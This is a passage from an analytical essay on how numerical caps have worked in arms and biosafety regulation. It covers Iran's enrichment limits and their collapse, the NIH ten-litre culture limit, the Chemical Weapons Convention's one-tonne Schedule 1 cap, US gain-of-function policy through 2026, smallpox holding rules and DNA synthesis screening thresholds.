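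Iran kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would start breaking them and would take a further step every 60 days unless the remaining parties compensated it for the American sanctions, according to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019). Iran exceeded the stockpile limit on 1 July and began enriching beyond 3.67 per cent later that month. It notified the IAEA of its breaches in advance and offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association reasonably interpreted this as bargaining rather than an attempt to build a bomb quickly.

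Iran's later steps were more serious. According to Responsible Statecraft, after assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in late 2020, Iran adopted a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and less cooperation with inspectors. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week".

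The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. The 2015 limit was 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, so the stockpile was nearly 50 times the limit.

### Whether the numbers or the bargain failed

The limits kept Iran's estimated breakout time at about a year while both sides honoured the agreement. In January 2019, eight months after the American withdrawal, the US director of national intelligence still estimated it at about a year. The political bargain failed before the limits did. Iran had accepted them in exchange for sanctions relief, and it lost its main reason to comply when the relief stopped. Setting the cap at 3,000 or 8,000 centrifuges would not have changed that.

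However, the choice of limits probably made the agreement easier to attack. Trump objected to its terms, including its expiry dates and its omission of missiles. Permanent caps might have won more support in Washington, but Iran might have refused them. The agreement collapsed before its expiry dates, so nobody can know whether it would have coped with them.

Bunn (2026), in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, blames the American withdrawal for freeing Iran to produce highly enriched uranium and develop better centrifuges. JINSA (2026) argues that both the agreement and the later air strikes focused too narrowly on known enrichment sites, and so produced only temporary results. The two views are compatible, because a limit can work until a party withdraws and still cover only part of the danger.

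### Air strikes and the loss of inspections

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back earlier UN sanctions through a procedure linked to the 2015 agreement. The revived Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, so its legal limit fell to zero at a time when inspectors could no longer check it. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the resolutions are back in force.

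The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting continued until a ceasefire on 8 April. In June, Iran and the United States agreed a memorandum, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Under it, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two countries had until 17 August to negotiate a final agreement but did not reach one.

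Since the June 2025 strikes, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power plant. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the strikes began, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

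The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and American intelligence said in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. But the 60 per cent uranium probably survived, and it would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November the IAEA reported regular traffic outside the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is believed to keep the uranium. The bombing reduced Iran's capacity further than the 2015 agreement had, but it left outsiders much less able to estimate what remained.

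Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was still willing to negotiate if the Americans were sincere (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

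### What the same limits would achieve now

The 2015 limits would delay Iran less today, even if it accepted all of them again. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) warned that Iran's new knowledge had already reduced the agreement's value. According to Foreign Affairs, by June 2025 Iran's best centrifuges were about six times as efficient as those it had in 2015, and it could install them faster.

*Coming Up Short*, by one of the article's co-authors (writing as strategicsimplicity), estimates that the old limits would now give Iran a breakout time of four to five months. Removing every installed centrifuge and all enriched uranium would extend it to only six or seven months. The author calls these calculations crude. They also assume that Iran has enough centrifuges ready to install, which outsiders cannot check because the IAEA has not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since early 2021.

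A cap on installed centrifuges cannot go below zero, so a new agreement would have to gain time in other ways. One proposal is to destroy any stored centrifuges and restore checks on their manufacture. In 2015 there was a good case for leaving the spare machines in a monitored hall at Natanz, but it depended on inspectors knowing where the machines were.

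## Volume limits on recombinant DNA cultures and chemical weapons agents

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told the scientists it funded not to grow certain genetically engineered microbes in more than ten litres of culture. Nobody knew then whether these microbes would harm anyone, whereas governments already knew what bombs, reactors and centrifuges could do when they limited them. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise caps the amounts of substances that armies had already used to kill people.

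Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources. If a scientist puts a human gene into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the gene each time it divides and may also make the protein the gene encodes. The added DNA is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own DNA, according to NIH official Bernard Talbot in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

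### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object because he worried that genes from a tumour virus could end up in a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the NIH director who issued the guidelines.

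In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. About 150 people, a third of them scientists from abroad, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed that most work could go ahead with safeguards, which should be strict at first and change as evidence came in. They also listed a few experiments that should wait, including growing more than ten litres of microbes that made harmful products.

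NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, after its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had debated three versions. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

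### What the ten-litre limit covered

The guidelines ruled out six kinds of experiment for the time being (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). One ban depended on the size of the experiment. The other five depended on its type, as later controls on pathogen research would, and covered, for example, work with the genes for very powerful toxins and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

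The original wording appears in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). It barred "large-scale experiments (e.g., more than 10 liters of culture)" only with recombinant DNA "known to make harmful products". The main rule gave ten litres as an example of large scale, but a later list of researchers' duties used it as the definition.

The advisory committee could make exceptions if researchers took special biological precautions and used equipment designed for large volumes. Singer adds that exceptions were for experiments of direct benefit to society.

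NIH limited culture volume because microbes are more likely to escape as the scale of the work increases. A larger vessel can also release more of them at once, and the argument that the weakened bacteria were safe depended partly on accidents being small. Singer reports that standard laboratory strains were unlikely to spread their recombinant DNA if an accident released a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria.

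Inserted DNA could survive a large spill even under the stronger form of biological containment, which limited its chance of surviving in nature to one in 100 million. If a dense culture holds a billion bacteria per millilitre, 10 litres contain 10 trillion. Spilling all of it could leave up to 100,000 survivors, and spilling 1,000 litres could leave up to 10 million.

This explains why volume mattered but not why the limit was ten litres. The number was probably a rough boundary between laboratory and industrial work, and Japan later set its own at 20 litres. Some scientists objected that special facilities could safely contain larger volumes. NIH acknowledged the dispute and left the advisory committee to judge each case.

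Volume was easy to measure, but nobody outside the laboratory routinely measured it. Scientists had to declare their plans, and a committee at their own institution certified the facilities and training. NIH's main sanction was withholding research money.

### Insulin and the requests to scale up

Companies soon wanted to grow cultures far larger than ten litres. Diabetics at the time relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1978 scientists at Genentech, a Californian company, used bacteria to make human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly planned to sell it.

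Two years earlier, in 1976, the NIH director had explained the guidelines using an insulin-producing bacterium as an example of a microbe that could be useful in a laboratory but "a nuisance or possibly dangerous" if it could survive in nature. If it settled in someone's gut, for instance, it might keep making insulin that the person did not need.

The 1978 guidelines required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments above ten litres. Companies voluntarily submitted several proposals. Talbot reports that the advisory committee studied them carefully and recommended approval, and that NIH then approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and two other proteins.

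Critics wanted studies of the risks before NIH granted such exceptions. In early 1980 some argued that nobody had investigated what would happen if people were exposed to large quantities of bacteria making human hormones. They feared severe allergic reactions and autoimmune disease. They also wanted tests of how to dispose of the bacteria, health monitoring for workers, and binding rules for companies.

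Some of their evidence was weaker than it sounded. They pointed out that engineered bacteria could survive in the human gut for four days, but Singer had already reported that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, survived passage through the gut. The important question was whether the strain would colonize the gut, and it usually did not.

The critics had a better argument about the missing studies. Experts at a 1977 workshop had concluded that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. This was reassuring about infection, but a factory worker who inhaled a hormone-producing microbe might face a different hazard. In April 1980 NIH published recommendations for physically containing large cultures, which reduced the likely exposure but did not establish how harmful exposure would be.

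In October 1982, the US Food and Drug Administration approved insulin made in bacteria, about four years after scientists first produced it. Testing a new drug takes years, so the ten-litre limit probably did not delay approval much.

### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

At first, the guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research. Other federal agencies then adopted them for the work they funded. Congress considered extending them to industry. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

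Some states and cities acted on their own. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months while a board of residents studied whether to allow it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA when they were appointed. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research, largely under NIH's rules. The council agreed in February 1977.

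Elsewhere, companies could legally have ignored the guidelines. Most complied, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The OTA's *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984) explains that they saw compliance as in their own interest. This was probably in large part because a company caught breaking the guidelines would have given Congress a reason to revive the bills.

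NIH also made compliance easier. In January 1980 it added a procedure that let companies register experiments and protected the trade secrets they submitted. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees.

The OTA found no publicised evidence that any company had broken the rules. But NIH depended on what companies chose to report, so an unreported violation might have gone unnoticed.

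### From a prohibition to a trigger

In December 1978 NIH relaxed the guidelines as a whole, lowering the containment requirements for most work, exempting the experiments it considered least hazardous and creating a procedure for further changes. It also enlarged the advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

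Revisions then came about every three months. In January 1980 NIH reduced the requirements for some work with K-12, which Johnson says was the host in about 80 per cent of studies. In July 1981 NIH exempted most research with K-12 and a few other hosts.

In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for NIH-funded institutions.

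After these changes, the ten-litre limit remained as a threshold for extra requirements. By 1984, American researchers needed only a review by their local safety committee to exceed it, although NIH also specified how to contain large cultures. *Notice Pertinent to the April 2002 Revisions* (2002) still lists experiments above ten litres as a separate category. In a later edition of its guidelines, NIH required scientists to get local approval before starting any experiment in the section containing this category.

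The containment rules in *Appendix K* of the 2002 guidelines also apply to cultures over ten litres, and set four levels. The lowest is for harmless strains with a long record of safe large-scale use, and requires little more than written instructions, training, protective clothing and a plan for spills. At the next level, workers must keep the culture in a closed system and filter the exhaust gases. The highest level adds airlocks or similar entry areas, showers and controlled ventilation. For organisms that need maximum containment even in a small laboratory, NIH sets the large-scale requirements case by case.

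This arrangement makes better use of volume than the original ban did. Once a culture is large enough for the large-scale rules to apply, their strictness depends on the organism. A company can therefore grow a familiar, harmless strain in a very large vessel without meeting requirements meant for dangerous organisms.

Other countries had different rules for large cultures in the early 1980s. Switzerland allowed researchers to scale up without special approval, and Britain considered each case separately. Japan required government permission above 20 litres, which only six companies had obtained. The OTA judged Japan's policy the worst for companies and expected two sets of containment rules to replace it.

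### A useful pause or a false alarm

One defense of the limit is that it gave scientists time to learn. NIH adopted it when they had little evidence about the risks, allowed exceptions from the start and loosened its rules as the evidence improved. It also paid for experiments to assess the risks. The limit appears to have caused only modest delays, since insulin and other products won approval within a few years.

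Others would say the danger never existed. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. The OTA found that most experts thought early estimates had drastically overstated the risk. Dixon reported in *Biotech Safety Issue Downplayed* that participants in a safety session at a later European biotechnology congress expressed "virtually no concern" about large-scale production.

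The record strongly supports the sceptics about ordinary engineered bacteria, including those that make insulin. But it does not show that the 1976 limit was pointless, because that limit covered only recombinant DNA known to make harmful products. A large vessel of toxin-producing bacteria would be dangerous even if recombinant DNA posed no special risk.

The pause was also reasonable given what scientists knew in 1976. But most of what they learned during it was about the organisms, including that K-12 was a safe host. Their research did not show that ten litres was the right limit, and NIH could relax the rule without finding out how the danger changed with volume.

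### The one-tonne limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. Governments still need small amounts of chemical agents for purposes such as testing gas masks, detectors and antidotes, so the treaty caps the quantity they can keep.

The strictest limits apply to the chemicals on Schedule 1, which countries have developed or could develop as weapons and which have few or no peaceful uses. They include the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts it can justify. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time. It may also acquire no more than one tonne in a year, which prevents it from repeatedly using up its stock and making more.

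One tonne is tiny compared with military stockpiles. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the convention, and the United States about 28,000.

The convention also limits where countries can make Schedule 1 chemicals. Each may have a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. All the vessels larger than five litres may together hold no more than 500, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. The treaty allows smaller amounts elsewhere:

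| Where the limit applies | Permitted purposes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year |
| The single small-scale facility | The same | Vessels of up to 100 litres each and 500 litres in total |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg per year |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical and pharmaceutical | 10 kg per year each |
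| Laboratories | Research, medical and pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g per year each |

The one-tonne limit caps the total quantity, while the vessel limits restrict production capacity. They support each other because inspectors can measure a vessel directly but have to check the tonnage partly against a country's own records. Producing a large arsenal would also require more or bigger equipment, which a government would find harder to explain than a false entry in its records.

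The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A country must describe its small-scale facility in detail and report each year on what it made, used and stored there, and on what it plans to make next. Inspectors check the vessel sizes on their first visit. The treaty then provides for regular inspections and monitoring instruments to confirm that the country has declared its production correctly and stayed within one tonne. Laboratories making less than 100 grams a year are exempt from these declarations and inspections.

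These checks cannot rule out a secret plant elsewhere, although the convention allows members to request an inspection of any suspicious site. The quantity limits also cannot prevent attacks that need very little of a chemical. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a tiny fraction of a tonne of a Novichok nerve agent.

After the Salisbury attack, members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, with effect from 2020, but did not change the quantity or vessel limits. An earlier, very narrow amendment to the Schedule 1 rules let countries transfer up to five milligrams of saxitoxin, a toxin with diagnostic uses, without the usual 30 days' notice.

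The limits on chemical weapons agents have needed little revision, mainly because the permitted uses require so little. The amount of nerve agent needed to test protective equipment does not grow each year, and no industry wants to sell it in bulk. Engineered bacteria, however, had a large and growing market, so within a few years companies began asking to exceed the ten-litre limit on cultures.

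## Pathogen research: limits by type of experiment instead of size

The limits on nerve agents and bacterial cultures are based on the assumption that a smaller amount can do less harm. This is true of sarin, since a kilogram can poison far fewer people than a tonne, but not of a virus that spreads from person to person, because it keeps multiplying after it escapes.

A bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about a billion cells after 30 divisions, or 15 hours. A rule that made a laboratory start with a thousandth of the usual amount would delay it by only ten divisions, or five hours. Epidemics also grow exponentially at first, so a smaller release mostly delays them. Volume still affects the chance of an escape, as NIH recognised with its ten-litre limit, but with a contagious pathogen, one infected laboratory worker may be enough to start an outbreak.

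The US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, exempts laboratories that hold small enough amounts of certain toxins, but it has no exempt amount for the viruses and bacteria on its list. In 2023 the programme had 226 registered organisations and 8,599 registered people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

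Other rules concern the laboratory itself. A US government manual describes four biosafety levels, similar to NIH's 1976 containment levels, but the manual is advisory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2013 that the country had no national standards for building or running high-containment laboratories.

The rules about experiments have caused the most argument. "Gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen constantly in nature, and biologists make them routinely. Governments worry about the small part of this work that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The United States has repeatedly tried to define which experiments those are.

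### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two NIH-funded research groups announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* explains that the altered viruses passed through the air between ferrets. People rarely caught H5N1 from each other, but it killed an estimated 60 per cent of those who fell ill.

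Supporters of the research wanted to know whether natural bird flu could start a human pandemic, so that governments could watch for warning signs and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the virus would escape or someone would misuse the published results. Accident statistics could not settle the disagreement because no single body collects reports from all American laboratories.

H5N1 researchers voluntarily paused their work in 2012 and resumed about a year later. The pause was probably easy to comply with because it covered a single virus, but it did nothing about similar experiments on other viruses. In February 2013 the US government followed with two policy documents on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

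### The funding pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for a wider group of experiments, after a series of safety lapses at its own laboratories. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) defines the group as work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Scientists could still test natural strains, unless the tests were likely to have the same effect.

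NIH officials decided which projects met the definition and could steer researchers towards experiments outside it. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed the pause covered. The Blaze (2017), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the pause halted 21 projects, ten of which received exceptions, five for influenza and five for MERS.

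The pause changed the work of at least one prominent laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two bird flu studies, said when the pause ended that his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do. The team had been studying how bird flu adapts to mammals with a method that involved no live virus, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. A rule is usually weaker when people can switch to something it doesn't cover, but here the switch made the research safer.

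Even this fairly specific definition left room for dispute. An NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, published in 2016, combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH reportedly concluded that the pause didn't cover the study. Critics thought it did, while others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. The two sides disagreed about what counts as an enhancement, and measuring the amount of virus would not have settled that.

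### Three reviews in five years

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals one at a time (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

The new system covered potential pandemic pathogens that scientists had enhanced. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread easily and cause serious disease. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced one. A group at HHS then assessed the proposal against eight criteria and made a recommendation, which the funding agency could ignore.

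One criterion required that researchers have no safer way to answer the scientific question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told CIDRAP that researchers might always be able to meet it. If they ask whether a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, they can be certain of the answer only by doing the dangerous experiment. He doubted that the answer was worth much, since every natural strain is different. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University objected that the system exempted work done for disease surveillance, although an experiment's purpose does not make the resulting virus any safer.

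By January 2023 HHS had reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. No other federal department had set up its own review process. Three referrals in five years could mean such experiments were rare, or that officials interpreted "reasonably anticipated" narrowly.

The audit behind that count, GAO's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023), did not resolve the question. It found that the wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*). GAO asked the department to define the phrase.

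Outsiders could not check for themselves either, because HHS did not publish its assessments or report how many proposals researchers had withdrawn after a referral. Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not consistently disclose how many projects involved these pathogens.

### A clearer definition in 2024

In May 2024 the White House published a replacement that brought more research under special review. The final version was still narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

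The new policy had two categories. The first covered certain kinds of experiment on listed agents, and the list now included everything in the Federal Select Agent Program. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It applied if an experiment made a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, or weakened existing immunity to it, and the result might pose a significant threat to public health or national security. The starting organism did not matter. Research institutions reviewed work in both categories before the funding agency did, and the agency's parent department could also review work in the second.

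Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would still learn little about the risky projects. A newspaper article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described the rules as the clearest in the world for such research and argued that Congress should extend them to work the government did not fund.

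### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis grants

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an order that called for a replacement and, in the meantime, cut off or suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June NIH announced that it would end support for such research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend other projects.

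The order defined the research by its possible effects. One clause covered making a microbe resistant to useful treatments or helping it evade detection. Some experts warned within a day that the wording was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, and had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. These figures come from Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under the clause on resistance. The group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it.

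The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that scientists had safely done some of the halted tuberculosis experiments for more than 40 years. Its members have an interest in keeping their grants, but the objection is strong. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and doctors need to know how it resists treatment.

NIH staff had disagreed about the definition. Specialists at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might be covered, then removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered a pause for the full list. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it was inappropriate for staff to narrow the list, because they had been asked only to list projects that might qualify.

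A short pause can reasonably cover more experiments than a permanent ban, because it gives reviewers time to sort the cases. But this pause was still in force fourteen months later, when the White House kept it in place until agencies had issued guidance and set up a new review body.

### The ban of July 2026

The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for research with any of seven outcomes, if the research could also cause significant harm to society:

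- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The first item includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. The policy does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

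Officials describe the change as a move from lists of pathogens to an assessment of risk. Decisions now depend partly on how likely a listed outcome is judged to be. The government will not fund research with a "substantial risk" of such an outcome. Research that "could potentially" have one may go ahead if a single new federal review body finds that the ban does not apply. An outcome counts only if experts think it has a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Officials must also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the ban covers the same project.

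Researchers must first judge in writing whether their project raises concern, and their institution certifies that judgement. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. A scientist or university that violates the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. Because of these penalties, many researchers will probably avoid work close to the limits.

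Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 rules, said the new ones could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. HHS welcomed the policy. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the policy could help raise foreign standards to American ones, but he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

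Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies, for which the policy sets two deadlines. One passage allows 120 days, which ended in mid-November 2026, and another allows 180, which will end in mid-January 2027. Meanwhile, NIH is rewriting its general laboratory rules. In August, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy covering all biohazards to replace the guidelines that began with the ten-litre limit.

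### Research that funding rules do not reach

All the American policies since 2014 have worked through federal funding. A consultancy estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens is done in the private sector, the Congressional Research Service reports. The Select Agent Program also covers private laboratories, but only if they work with an agent on its list.

The 2026 policy narrows the gap slightly. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report risky projects that other funders support. Those that take none are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and not doing so may count against them if they later apply for funding. The White House acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law.

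Foreign research is even harder to regulate, because the United States can withhold its own money from work in China but cannot prevent the Chinese government from funding it. The Congressional Research Service warns that strict funding rules could push scientists towards private laboratories or more permissive countries.

### Two laboratories and a fifth of a genome

A few rules on pathogens do set numerical limits, and the best known concerns smallpox. After vaccination eradicated the disease, countries agreed through the World Health Organization (WHO) to keep the virus in only two places, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector laboratory in Siberia.

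This is a cap on the number of laboratories. Either one may hold many samples, and destroying half of them would hardly reduce the danger, since more could be grown from the rest. But closing one laboratory would remove a place from which the virus could escape or be stolen. WHO can also inspect two known sites far more easily than it could count virus particles.

The cap does not work for samples that nobody knows about. In July 2014, a few months before the funding pause, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on NIH's campus in Maryland. The vials had been there for decades, while the United States believed it was complying with the cap.

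WHO also bars any other institution from holding more than 20 per cent of the smallpox genome at once. The full genome has about 186,000 base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, so the limit is roughly 37,000. Scientists can therefore study individual genes or develop diagnostic tests without having the whole virus.

The limit works because a fifth of a genome cannot cause smallpox. But it applies to each institution separately, so several could together hold much more. It also depends on institutions reporting honestly, and it treats every part of the genome alike, although some genes matter more to the disease than others. The American ban on recreating eradicated agents restricts some of the same work without setting a numerical limit, at least for research with federal funding.

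### Screening DNA by length

Many biologists order custom DNA from companies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy on these orders that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the single letters of a DNA strand. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

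Once an order reaches the trigger threshold of 50 nucleotides, the supplier has to compare it with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. The White House's 2024 framework had initially set the threshold at 200 nucleotides and planned to lower it to 50 in October 2026. A lower threshold catches more attempts to order a dangerous sequence in pieces, but it also produces more false alarms because short stretches of DNA from a dangerous organism often appear in harmless relatives.

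Length determines which orders a supplier checks, but whether an order is judged dangerous depends on its sequence. The rule therefore combines a length threshold with a definition by type. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening software.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that someone could stay under the threshold by ordering short fragments from different suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gronvall pointed out that scientists can also modify a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Under the policy, new benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, but manufacturers are only encouraged to replace or buy back the machines already in use.

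Customers without federal funding may still use uncertified suppliers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could also influence companies abroad, since foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

### Whether a number would have worked better

Rules based on the type of experiment have restrained pathogen research more than a limit on quantity could have. The bird flu experiments that started the debate would have fallen well below a ten-litre limit, and a limit low enough to stop them would also have closed ordinary hospital laboratories. The 2014 pause halted specific projects but let work on natural strains continue.

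But these rules have been much less predictable than most of the numerical caps. Even the long dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests gradually narrowed as the data improved. In 2025, NIH's specialists and its deputy director had the same grant files but produced different lists. More data about tuberculosis would not have settled their disagreement, which was about how unlikely a danger had to be before they could ignore it.

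The 2014 definition was probably the most workable because it named three kinds of virus and two effects, but it could not cover pathogens it did not name. Officials later fixed this by dropping the names, and researchers now have to predict both the result of an experiment and how a reviewer will judge it.

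## What made the limits hold or fail

How long a limit lasts is a poor guide to how much it achieves. American officials left the 3,800-megawatt reactor limit in place for 34 years, although it restrained almost nobody. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges to meet the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement, which broke down within four years.

| Quantity capped | Kind of cap | Number relative to practice at the time | Who checked | Main substitution | Duration | How it ended |
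|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from a US power reactor: 3,800 MWt | Unit | About the largest plants then proposed | AEC, then NRC | More reactors | 1973–2007 | NRC withdrew it as unnecessary |
| Yield of a US or Soviet nuclear test: 150 kilotons | Unit | Below the largest recent tests | Each other, mostly by seismology | More accurate missiles | Since 1976 | Never formally ended, but both countries stopped testing |
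| US and Soviet missile launchers (SALT I) | Total | Roughly existing levels | Each other, by satellite | More warheads per missile | 1972–1977 | Expired; SALT II followed |
| US and Russian deployed warheads: 1,550 (New START) | Total | Low enough to require some cuts | Each other, by satellite and inspection | Extra weapons for bombers | 2011–2026 | Expired without a replacement |
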